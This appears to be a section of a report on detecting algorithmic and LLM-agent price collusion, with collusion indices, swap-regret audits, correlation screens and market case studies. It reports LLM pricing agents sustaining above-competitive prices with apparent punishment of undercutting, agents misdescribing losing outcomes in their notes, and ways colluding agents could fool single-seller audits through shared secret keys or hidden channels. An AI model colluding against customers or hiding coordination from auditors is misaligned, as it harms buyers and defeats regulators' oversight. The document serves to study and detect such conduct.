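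Much of the research uses the same simulated market, including Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

*q*₁ = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1].

The final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.925.

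| Price both sellers charge | Share of customers each serves | Profit of each | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.47 | 47% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 | 36% | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 11% | 0.160 | −0.55 |

At 1.70, the index is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71. That price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it brings in most of the extra profit. The last row shows that a negative index can mean that prices are far too high, because sellers that charge above the monopoly price drive customers away.

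### What learning algorithms and language models do in this market

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues introduced this market to the study of algorithmic collusion in 2020. They had copies of a program set prices by *Q-learning*, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in each situation. Although the programs remembered only the previous round, prices settled above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other cut too before both returned to the high price. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that reading the code would not have revealed any intent to collude.

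Economists questioned whether firms would use Q-learning for pricing, because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can exploit it. LLMs need no such training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents play the pricing game for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or that its competitor was a program.

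Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and average prices in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level with both. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability" than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The instructions with that warning brought profits close to the monopoly level. After a rival cut its price, the agents on average set lower prices for several rounds, which is consistent with punishment. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2.

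The choice of model matters at least as much as the wording. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the market, which moves the competitive price to 1.33 and the monopoly price to 2.05. Each seller ran on its provider's cheapest model. When all four used the same model, the average index over 20 runs was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers' average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and it never settled, so their negative index does not reflect hard competition.

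Some of the other high prices also had little to do with strategy. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 in every run, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed there. Each seller in those markets earned less than half its competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After round 30, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only about one time in five. These results look more like a shared habit of starting high and then no longer adjusting than like a cartel that consistently punishes undercutting.

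An index for a single seller can also flag the wrong seller. When Lee mixed the models, Gemini tended to raise the market's price, but DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more than Gemini sellers because they charged a few cents less. An investigator who looked for the highest profit would suspect the DeepSeek and Claude sellers, which only followed the higher price, and overlook the Gemini sellers that kept it up.

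LLM sellers don't collude in every kind of market. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated five sellers and five buyers, all LLM agents, bargaining for 30 rounds. Sellers that could message one another kept asking for more than the competitive price of 90, while sellers without messages stopped doing so after the first ten rounds. The sellers with messages earned less in total (about 451 against 613), though the estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. Sellers lose sales when they hold out for a high price, which is another reason to look at prices as well as profits.

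### Innocent reasons for a high index

The index is accurate only if its benchmarks are, and those depend on costs that an outsider rarely knows. Suppose each unit in the two-seller market actually costs 1.20 to make, so the competitive price is about 1.65. An investigator who believes the cost is 1 will calculate an index of 0.58 even when both sellers charge the competitive price.

Unusual demand has a similar effect. If there are 20% more customers than the investigator assumed, two sellers that charge the competitive price of 1.47 will score 0.39. An index based on prices avoids this error, since the number of customers doesn't affect the competitive price in this market. But such an index doesn't help if customers have become less sensitive to price, because that raises the competitive price.

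The algorithm may also have explored too little to find that a lower price would earn more. Two copies of the same program are especially prone to this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which identical algorithms with no randomness try the same prices at the same time. In the earlier example of two firms with a unit cost of 6 and 100 customers, each firm earns 200 a week when both charge 10. If both test a price of 9 in the same week, each earns 150 and learns that 9 is worse than 10. A firm that tested 9 alone would have earned 300.

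Buyers overpay in this last case, just as they would with a cartel, but the cause is shared origin. The index measures only the result, so an auditor can't use it to distinguish the two causes.

### Could the seller have earned more?

A different audit asks what the seller could have done with the opportunities it had. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking whether it would have earned more by systematically replacing each price it charged with another, while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. The gain from the best set of replacements is the seller's *calibrated regret*, also known as *swap regret*:

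R = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

Here *p*ₜ is the price in round *t*, *T* is the number of rounds, and σ is a rule that assigns each price a replacement, which may be the same price. The profit *u*ₜ(*p*) is (*p* − *c*)*x*ₜ(*p*), where *c* is the unit cost and *x*ₜ(*p*) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price *p* in that round.

For example, a seller with a unit cost of 6 charges 8 in 50 quiet weeks and 10 in 50 busy weeks. The table shows what it would have earned per week at each price.

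| Weeks | Price charged | Profit at 8 | Profit at 9 | Profit at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 8 | 120 | 84 | 40 |
| Busy | 10 | 220 | 270 | 240 |
| Average | | 170 | 177 | 140 |

The seller earned an average of (120 + 240)/2 = 180 a week. In quiet weeks it chose the best price. In busy weeks it would have earned 30 more by charging 9 instead of 10, and since half the weeks were busy, its swap regret is 15 a week.

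A simpler test checks whether the best single price would have earned more than the seller did. This seller would pass, because charging 9 every week earns only 177. The profit it gains by using what it knows about quiet weeks hides the profit it misses in busy ones. Hartline and colleagues give an example of the same problem under collusion. Two sellers charge 0.66, but one can recognize customers with little to spend and charges them 0.30. No single price would earn that seller more, but charging its other customers 0.60 instead of 0.66 would.

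Sellers that collude should fail the audit because each is giving up an immediate gain. In the example of two firms that both charge 10, each could have earned 399 a week instead of 200 by undercutting the other, so its regret is 199. The calculation takes the rival's prices as given and ignores the price war that would follow. A firm that keeps its price high only because it fears such a war therefore fails, even if the high price maximizes its long-run profit.

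That is deliberate, because Hartline and colleagues regard prices that depend on future punishment as collusive, whether or not anyone agreed to them. In effect, the audit requires a firm to ignore its rivals' reactions, which Turner thought no court could sensibly order. A program can do this, since known algorithms reduce swap regret toward zero whatever the rivals do. But that doesn't answer Turner's other objection, that a firm that considers its rivals' reactions is only acting rationally.

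A seller can pass the audit even if its prices move with its rivals' prices, since all the sellers may be responding to the same change in demand.

### The records and how much data they require

Nobody can directly observe what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The proposed solution is to have the seller's algorithm choose prices partly at random and record the probability of each possible price, the price it drew, and the amount it sold in each round.

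Suppose the seller in the table charges 9 in a random 10% of busy weeks and sells 90 units each time. The auditor divides 90 by 0.1 and enters 900 for those weeks, then enters 0 for the others. The average is 90, which is the right estimate of weekly sales at a price of 9. Rare prices make the estimate jumpy, so the auditor needs a lot of data. A sufficient number of rounds is

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²,

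where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* is the highest one and π is the smallest probability of charging any of them. With this much data, a seller whose regret is at most *r* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* fails with the same probability.

With three prices, a top price of 1, a 10% minimum probability, 95% confidence and *r* = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.3 million rounds. A seller that changed its price every hour would need 146 years to complete them. With *r* = 0.006, the formula gives about 356 million rounds. That many rounds would guarantee the result even in unfavorable conditions, and an auditor may learn something useful from far fewer. Still, the method suits online markets with very frequent sales far better than it suits hotels.

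The estimate also assumes that the seller's random choices are unrelated to what its rivals charge in the same round. Two colluding sellers could break this assumption by drawing their "random" prices from the same secret key. They would always test low prices at the same time, so undercutting would look unprofitable in each seller's record, and an auditor who examined one seller at a time could pass both.

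The auctioneer already has better data for A and B. It knows every bid, so it can calculate what A's agent would have gained with a different bid, without random experiments. In the earlier example, both agents bid 6 for an item worth 10. A's agent could have gained 3.99 instead of 2 by bidding 6.01, so its regret is 1.99.

### When the regulator doesn't know the costs

Requiring every price to have some chance of being used is awkward for a seller that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement but resolves missing data against the seller. Because a higher price can't sell more than a lower one, the auditor assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did use. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

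In the table's busy weeks, the seller would sell 110 units at 8 and 90 at 9. If its algorithm sometimes tries 8 but never 9, the auditor assumes the seller would also sell 110 at 9. The gain from charging 9 instead of 10 then appears to be 90 a week, when it is actually 30. A competitive seller might fail the audit for this reason, but it can correct the error by trying 9.

Missing information about costs favors the seller, because the auditor considers a range of plausible costs and uses the one that makes the seller's regret smallest. The seller in the table has a unit cost of 6 and a regret of 15. If the cost were 7, the regret would be zero, because charging 10 in busy weeks would earn 180, the same as charging 9, and 8 would still be the best price in quiet weeks. A regulator that can't rule out a cost of 7 has to pass this seller.

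The same thing happened in a simulation of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, rather than the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the particular market.

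An investigator who underestimates costs can find a high collusion index for honest sellers, while one who allows for high costs in the regret audit can miss overcharging. Not knowing costs matters much less when a tiny undercut wins the whole market. A's agent could explain its bid of 6 only if the item were worth 6.02 or less to firm A, and an auctioneer can often rule that out.

### High prices without threats

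If every seller has almost no swap regret, their prices approach an equilibrium of the one-round game, where threats are useless because there is no next round. In the pricing models these researchers study, the equilibrium prices are competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if only one of two sellers has almost no swap regret.

In the basic model, production costs nothing, prices range up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Competition would drive the price to almost zero. One seller, the *learner*, uses an algorithm with no swap regret in the long run. The other draws its price each round from the same probability distribution. It never reacts to the learner, so it can't threaten or punish.

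Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. A learner that charges *p* wins with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. It therefore learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25. The random seller wins the other half of the rounds at an average price of 0.25 and earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

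The random seller can do better by charging very high prices more often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best probabilities for a market with 100 possible prices. With these probabilities, the learner would earn the same profit at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, so a tiny adjustment is enough to make 0.98 its best choice. The random seller frequently undercuts that price. Each seller earns about 0.36, and customers pay about 0.73 on average. Neither owner could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm.

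The learner would pass a regret audit, since 0.98 is its best reply to what the other seller does. The random seller would fail, because it could win every round at 0.97 against a learner that charges 0.98. But undercutting the learner would gain it nothing in the long run, because the learner would soon lower its price too.

A seller can pass the audit, compete in every round and still charge almost the monopoly price. Passing shows that the seller priced well for the market it faced, which may include a rival that keeps prices high. To conclude that the market is competitive, a regulator has to audit every important seller, including any that set prices by hand.

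Researchers disagree about whether to call this outcome collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include it. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires at least two willing parties, and that here only the random seller departs from competition. If the definition also counted the learner as colluding, a seller would have no way to avoid colluding.

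Hartline has the stronger argument about the word, but the case is still hard to regulate. A seller that charges random high prices may be manipulating its rival or may just be bad at pricing, which has not historically been illegal. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who coauthored the original result, told Quanta Magazine for *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb." The two owners could also have secretly agreed that one would use the learner and the other the random prices, and their records would look exactly the same as if they had not.

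### What a result supports

A high price and high regret are separate findings, and an investigator who has both can narrow down the explanations.

| Price level | Swap regret | Explanations that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Collusion, fear of a price war, poor pricing, or a strategy that draws a rival's price up |
| High | Low | A best reply to a rival that charges a lot, or a higher cost than the investigator assumed |
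| Competitive | High | Poor pricing |
| Competitive | Low | Competition, possibly with a hidden link between the agents |

If the benchmark is sound, a high price shows that buyers are paying more than they would in competition, but not who is responsible. The higher price matters to buyers whatever its cause, and it may justify changing the market's rules.

High regret shows that the seller failed to take profit available in each round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang would make failing the audit a violation in itself, arguing that good algorithms are readily available and a business has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. This rule is reasonable for specialized pricing software but harsher on a small firm that lets a general-purpose LLM set its prices. If four of Lee's sellers all charged 2.60, any one of them could raise its profit from about 0.11 to 0.49 by cutting its own price to 1.90 while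 the others stayed at 2.60. The GPT agents kept to prices like these and would fail the audit, but this looks like incompetence, since their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers.

Neither audit establishes coordination, because both treat the rival as part of the seller's environment. Showing coordination requires evidence about the rival too, such as how it reacts when someone forces the seller to cut its price.

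## Testing pairs of agents for unexplained correlation

An auctioneer that has both A's and B's bids can calculate their residual correlation. It predicts each agent's bids from everything it can observe, subtracts each prediction from the actual bid, and correlates the differences, called *residuals*.

Suppose the season is the only observable cause, and the investigator has four rounds.

| Season | A predicted | A actual | A residual | B predicted | B actual | B residual |
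| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| Busy | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Quiet | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Quiet | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |

The bids have a correlation of 0.90 and the residuals 0.80, so the season explains little of the link between the two agents. But four rounds are too few to rule out chance. A standard test converts a correlation *r* over *n* rounds into

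*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] × √(*n* − 3),

and rejects independence at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Here *z* is only 1.1. The same correlation over 40 rounds would give 6.7.

### The test in highway repair

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, applied this test to contracts to seal road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas, where the lowest bidder won. They predicted each firm's bid from its distance to the site, how busy it was, how close its nearest rival was, and how much of its earlier work had been in the same state. They also included a term for each auction to account for anything that made a job unusually cheap or expensive for every firm.

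Four of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions failed the test, compared with about one expected by chance. Three of those pairs rarely met. The fourth, firms 2 and 4, had met in 67 auctions and had a residual correlation of −0.52. Firm 2 was the largest in the market, and its owner had received a prison sentence for rigging bids in the 1980s. Bajari and Ye suggest that phony bids could produce a negative correlation, since one firm must bid high whenever the other is supposed to win.

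All four pairs that failed had negative correlations, but some of the negative correlation probably comes from the method. With a separate term for each auction, the residuals in each auction must sum to zero, so if one firm's residual is positive, the others' must sum to a negative number. With three independent and equally variable bidders, this alone gives every pair a correlation of −0.5, and these auctions averaged about 3.3 bidders. In an auction with only A and B, subtracting the round's average would make their residuals exact opposites, with a correlation of −1, whatever the agents did.

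A pair can also pass because there is too little data. Firms 5 and 11 had a residual correlation of 0.89 but had met only four times, so the test could not reject independence.

The larger problem is that the model may omit a cause that affects both agents. Many pairs of firms failed when Bajari and Ye first ran the test. They described the pattern to contractors, who pointed out that firms do better in states whose regulations they know, so the researchers added a variable for earlier work in the state. They also warn that two firms that always use the same subcontractor's quote would have correlated residuals even if they had never communicated. Two AI agents that buy data from the same vendor are in much the same position.

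The result can be very different in another market. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) ran a similar test on frequent bidders for highway contracts in California and rejected independence for nearly all of them. The bidders may have formed one very large cartel, or the predictions may have left out something they all knew.

### What one bidder's record cannot show

A pairwise test needs both agents' bids, which an auditor of a single firm may not have. Xu and colleagues prove that for some links between bidders, there is no substitute for having both sets of bids.

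In the earlier example of bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller received 2/3 on average from independent bids but only 1/2 from identical ones. This is because the higher of two bids equals their average plus half the gap between them. The bids average 1/2 in both cases, but the gap averages 1/3 for independent bids and is always zero for identical ones. For normally distributed bids with standard deviation *s* and correlation *r*, the gap adds *s*√((1 − *r*)/π) to the seller's average revenue.

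Now suppose an auditor has only A's bids and uses a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders. A's bids follow the same probabilities whether or not they are linked to B's, so the test flags A 5% of the time in either case. Its *power*, the chance that it flags a bidder that is linked to another, therefore equals its false-positive rate, however long the record of A's bids. In a simulation with 20,000 rounds, a set of six statistics on one bidder's residuals flagged perfectly linked bidders 2% of the time, while the pairwise test flagged them every time.

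The collusion index and other comparisons of one seller's prices with a competitive benchmark are tests of this kind. (Regret audits use more information, but in the simulations of Xu and colleagues they did not separate linked bidders from honest ones whose bids were equally noisy.)

The proof requires the common influence to be new in every round. If it persists from one round to the next, A's residuals will also resemble A's own earlier residuals. In one simulation with a persistent influence, the correlation between a bidder's successive residuals was 0.40, which an auditor could see in that bidder's record alone. The auditor would still have to interpret it, because slow changes in firm A's stock could produce the same pattern.

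The proof also requires each agent's bids, taken alone, to stay competitive, but an ordinary cartel wants to change them. Bajari and Ye give the example of sellers who each calculate a competitive bid and multiply it by 1.1. The residuals of these bids remain uncorrelated, so the pairwise test misses them, though a price audit with good cost data could detect the extra 10%. The linked bidders of Xu and colleagues are the opposite case.

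Linked bidders do not always profit from the link. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and bid at random between 0 and 1, while a third always bids 0.9. If the two start to bid identically, the seller's average revenue falls from 0.9097 to 0.9050. But their combined profit also falls, from 0.0093 to 0.0050, because they now have one chance of beating 0.9 instead of two. The linked bidders did gain in every simulation Xu and colleagues checked in which every bidder's bids varied unpredictably.

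### How much correlation a shared model produces

Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions to measure how strongly a shared base model links agents' bids. They ran each model under three prompts, making 60 agents, for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. This gave 60 pairs of agents on the same model and 1,710 pairs on different models.

They then calculated the residual correlations that three auditors of increasing skill would find. Each auctioned order had six observable features, such as its size and urgency. The table gives the average correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

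| What the auditor uses to predict the bids | Same model | Different models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the six features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with squares and interactions, predicting only rounds left out of the fitting | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

A careless auditor would have found about twice as much correlation between copies of the same model as the strictest auditor did, and some correlation between different models. The correlation between different models disappeared once the auditor used all the features, so it came from the models responding similarly to the orders. Some correlation remained between copies of the same model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.078.

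*The Oracle's Fingerprint* had found highly correlated errors among forecasts by different companies' models. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task, because good forecasters all approach the same right answer and bidders have no such answer. The forecasting study's method of measuring errors also contributed to the contrast.

A correlation of 0.053 is small. Under the bell-curve formula, it reduces what the seller earns from two bidders' disagreement by less than 3%. An investigator with one suspect pair would need about 2,800 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if all honest pairs were independent. The 0.053 is also an average. By developer, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to +0.17, so copies of some models showed no positive correlation.

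The models included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. Current models may be more strongly or more weakly linked.

The correlation fell as temperature rose. Under the strictest auditor, it was 0.070 at a temperature of 0, 0.053 at 0.3, 0.009 at 0.6, and roughly zero at 1.0 and 1.4. Only the estimate at 0.3 is clearly different from zero on its own, but the downward trend within developers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature. This would make bids more erratic, as their spread rose from 10.1 to 18.1 over the same range. The rule would also address only accidental correlation, since two firms that wanted to coordinate could put the common element into their instructions.

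### Why lawful bidders force the threshold up

The 2,800-round calculation assumed that honest bidders are independent. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption in a live auction on Ethereum, a blockchain. Companies known as *builders* assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their block added to the chain. The bids are public, and each builder has a lasting identity. The data cover 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

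To keep false positives at 5%, a screen needs a threshold that only 5% of lawful pairs exceed. Among pairs that had shared at least 1,000 rounds, that threshold was 0.91. It fell to 0.05 when the researchers shuffled the bids to destroy any real link.

Much of the difference comes from operators that run several bidding identities, which is lawful and common in this market. After the researchers removed pairs that two sets of labels assigned to the same operator, the threshold was 0.81. It fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time. The copies of one model in the laboratory experiment averaged about a tenth of this lower threshold.

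More data does not help. For the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common, the researchers recalculated the thresholds from random samples of those rounds.

| Rounds used per pair | Threshold for the real bids | Threshold for shuffled bids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

Shuffled bids are correlated only by chance, which averages out over many rounds. Correlations between real pairs have lasting causes that are stronger in some pairs than in others, so a longer record measures each pair more precisely but doesn't make the pairs more alike.

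Xu and colleagues also tried to lower the threshold in other ways. Identifying which identities belonged to the same operator lowered it only from 0.916 to 0.905 in one comparison, and to 0.81 in the comparison behind their main result. Removing the five strongest patterns common to all the bids, which together made up 85.8% of the variation, left the threshold at 0.825. It also roughly doubled the threshold for shuffled bids, from 0.114 to 0.233, so the test became less sensitive for little benefit.

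The timing filter had the largest effect, but it depends on the assumption that builders who submit together share infrastructure. If some are separate companies reacting quickly to the same event, the filter removes the honest pairs that make screening hard, and 0.50 is too low.

The thresholds may also be too high, because the researchers had to treat every pair they could not link to a common operator as lawful. If some of those pairs were colluding, the screen's baseline for normal behavior includes the conduct it is supposed to catch.

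A screen for conspiracies would first flag five pairs of identities in the data. The two identities in each pair bid with correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other for the lead. The explanation is lawful, since one operator ran both identities in each pair.

When the threshold is high, builders can cause substantial losses without exceeding it. Xu and colleagues estimate that a group of five builders with a correlation of 0.50 could cost the sellers 4.6% of their revenue without exceeding the lower threshold, compared with 0.46% for two builders.

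These builders do not run LLMs, and the agents in the experiment were not bidding real money in a market. The study therefore shows that a shared model can link bids and, separately, that lawful links can be strong enough to hide such an effect. It doesn't establish how strongly honest LLM agents' bids would be correlated in a real auction. The threshold might be much lower in markets where few operators run several identities and the investigator can observe most costs.

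### Screens that use other clues

The threshold is high because one pair is compared with other pairs. An investigator can sometimes compare a pair with its own past instead. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) recommends looking for abrupt changes in pricing. High margins are a poor screen because many industries have them for innocent reasons, such as patents or highly differentiated products. A sharp rise in margins is harder to explain innocently when neither demand nor costs account for it.

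The same reasoning applies to correlation. If A's and B's residuals have had a correlation of 0.6 for years, a shared supplier may be the reason. If the correlation jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 in one week, the investigator can ask what happened that week. More data does help here, because each pair's history serves as its baseline. A simultaneous model update could still be an innocent explanation for the jump, and this comparison would miss a link that existed from the first round.

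Harrington distinguishes screening from *verification*, which tries to exclude competition as the explanation. He also considers what it would cost a cartel to beat each test. Firms can avoid correlated residuals at no cost by scaling up their competitive bids. Hiding a price rise is more expensive, because the cartel has to raise its price slowly or by less than it would like.

Competition authorities already screen human bidders for signs of collusion. Most of the 16 authorities that sent written contributions to the OECD's November 2022 meeting on cartel screening used screens or intended to (OECD, 2023). They applied the screens almost entirely to public purchasing, where governments hold the bids.

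One such screen measures how narrowly the winner wins. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, examined about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. The lowest bid wins these auctions, and surprisingly few losing bids were just above it. A cartel could produce this gap if the firms that had agreed to lose bid well above the chosen winner to make sure it won.

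A competing firm would take advantage of such a gap by bidding slightly more, since it would win just as often and earn more on every contract. Suppose a firm wins 20% of its auctions. If it is competing, raising its bids by 1% must reduce its chance of winning to 19.8% or less, because otherwise the higher bids would bring in more money at no greater cost. This holds whatever private information the firms have and however their costs are correlated, so long as costs are not negative and winning one contract doesn't change the cost of the next. The pairwise test is not similarly robust to information that the investigator lacks.

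In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, raising a bid by 0.08% would hardly have reduced the chance of winning, while cutting it by 2% would have increased that chance from 22.6% to 66.2%. Chassang and colleagues calculated that at most 40% of the bids there could have been competitive, assuming that every firm bid between 2.5% and 50% above its cost. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data for collusion. The gap disappeared from three groups' bids after the investigation began. The fourth had initially denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time.

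Chassang and colleagues note that failing their test does not by itself prove collusion. The test works for sellers because their costs can't fall below zero. A and B are buyers, and nothing similar limits how much an item may be worth to them, so the auctioneer would have to assume a plausible maximum.

### Rivals that share bidding software

Australia's main electricity market is a real auction where large batteries bid using shared software. The batteries charge when power is cheap, usually around midday, and sell it in the evening. Their owners rely on software to submit bids for every five-minute period. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) linked 42 batteries to 11 software providers. Tesla and Fluence served two-thirds of the capacity whose provider was known.

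Bids from batteries with the same provider tended to change together, and did so even more after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. This information also helped batteries save their power for when it was scarce, so correlation can increase as a market improves. Eschenbaum points out that software that optimizes separately for each owner would still produce correlated bids if it gave all its customers the same forecast.

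Eschenbaum therefore tested whose profits the bids served by taking a battery that was holding back power, changing its bid to offer more, and recalculating the market's prices and everyone's profits. Suppose the change would have earned the owner $100 but lowered the price, costing rival owners with the same software $150. An owner interested only in its own profit would have sold the extra power. Holding back makes sense if the software counts each dollar the rivals lose as at least 100/150, or two-thirds, of a dollar the owner gains.

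The estimated weight was close to 1, as if a single company owned all of a provider's batteries. This effect appeared only in the evening peak and only where the provider handled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. There was no sign of it below 30%, and there were too few separate owners to test for it above 70%. Eschenbaum estimates that it costs consumers about $5.5 million a year.

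Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups of batteries that did not share the provider but were similar in number and size. None of them explained the restraint as well as the real group did. The effect was also concentrated in bids submitted within 15 minutes of delivery, when forecasts are accurate, so poor forecasting is an unlikely cause. The calculation depends on an estimate of what stored energy would be worth later in the day, and it doesn't show why the software behaves this way or whether anyone intended it to.

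This test is more demanding than residual correlation, and more informative. The auctioneer could apply the same idea by checking whether A's agent holds back when that benefits B but not when it benefits an unrelated bidder equally. If the agents only shared a habit of bidding low, A's agent would normally hold back in both cases.

### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to use bids to distinguish one operator with multiple identities from a conspiracy when the two look the same. They propose counting the independent decision-makers in the market instead.

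The usual measure of concentration is the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the bidders' squared shares. Ten equal bidders give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a single bidder gives 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration. The Ethereum figures below use each bidder's share of leading bids on one day.

| What counts as one bidder | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized equivalent |
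| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each bidding identity | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Each operator, according to the labels | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Each operator, with similar bidders merged as well | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.18. By that standard, the market looks competitive when each identity is counted separately, but highly concentrated when identities are grouped by operator.

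The last row is less reliable than the one above it. Grouping bidders by behavior alone raised the index by 42% to 189%, depending on the settings and even on the order in which the program processed ties. At one setting, the grouping split a single operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels kept apart. The labels are also incomplete. They covered 24 of the 48 builders active that day, because the method can identify an operator only if its builder has won a block. The count is therefore a partial one for a single day, and a regulator with the power to demand ownership records could do much better than researchers working from public data.

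A regulator could use the count without accusing anyone. It could require bidders to declare who operates them, and publish concentration by operator as well as by identity. If few independent bidders remain, the seller could protect itself against both conspiracy and accidental links by setting a minimum price or recruiting new bidders. The count also matters for mergers. If two bidding software companies merged, an index based on who owns the batteries would not change, but the new company might pass the 30% level at which Eschenbaum found bids that protected rivals' profits.

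Deciding how to count bidders that share a model is harder than counting operators. Suppose A and B are two of five equal bidders. The index is 0.20 if they are counted separately and 0.28 if they are counted as one. If the same company secretly runs both, 0.28 is the right figure. But if they only rent the same base model, and their residual correlation is the 0.053 from the experiment, they are equivalent to 1.9 independent bidders under the formula for the effective number of agents. Counting them as one would then greatly overstate concentration. A regulator should therefore record the operator, the bidding software and the base model separately, and treat bidders as one only where it has evidence that one party controls their bids or that the bids protect one another's profits.

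## Experiments that separate the explanations

A hidden cause that sets both agents' bids can produce any pattern of matching bids, so the investigator needs to vary one agent's bids independently of that cause. A coin toss can do this by deciding whether A's agent must bid 5 or 8 in a given round. If B's agent bids higher after a forced 8 than after a forced 5, A's bid has influenced B's, whatever else the agents have in common.

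An investigator can run these experiments on copies of the agents, and an operator can run some of them on its own agent in the real market.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose A's and B's agents submit similar, low bids. The table shows what each explanation predicts for each of four changes. These predictions come from reasoning about how each explanation works, not from experiments.

| Change | Common response | Shared origin | Tacit coordination | Hidden channel |
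| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide each agent's bids from the other | Similarity stays | Similarity stays | Similarity fades | Stays, unless the bids carry the signal |
| Force A's agent to bid high for one round | B's agent carries on | B's agent carries on | B's agent retaliates, then both return to low bids | B's agent carries on if a key sets its bids, but may retaliate otherwise |
| Replace A's base model | Similarity stays | Similarity weakens | Weakens at first, then may recover | Stays if the new model can still use the key or channel |
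| Give the agents different outside information | Similarity weakens | Weakens, except for fixed habits such as round numbers | Stays if the agents still see each other's bids | Stays if they exchange messages, but weakens if they combine a key with public data |

Replacing a base model should distinguish a common response from a shared origin, which hiding the bids doesn't do. Hiding the bids can also miss tacit coordination. Two agents may keep matching without seeing any bids if each chooses a focal point because it expects the other to choose it.

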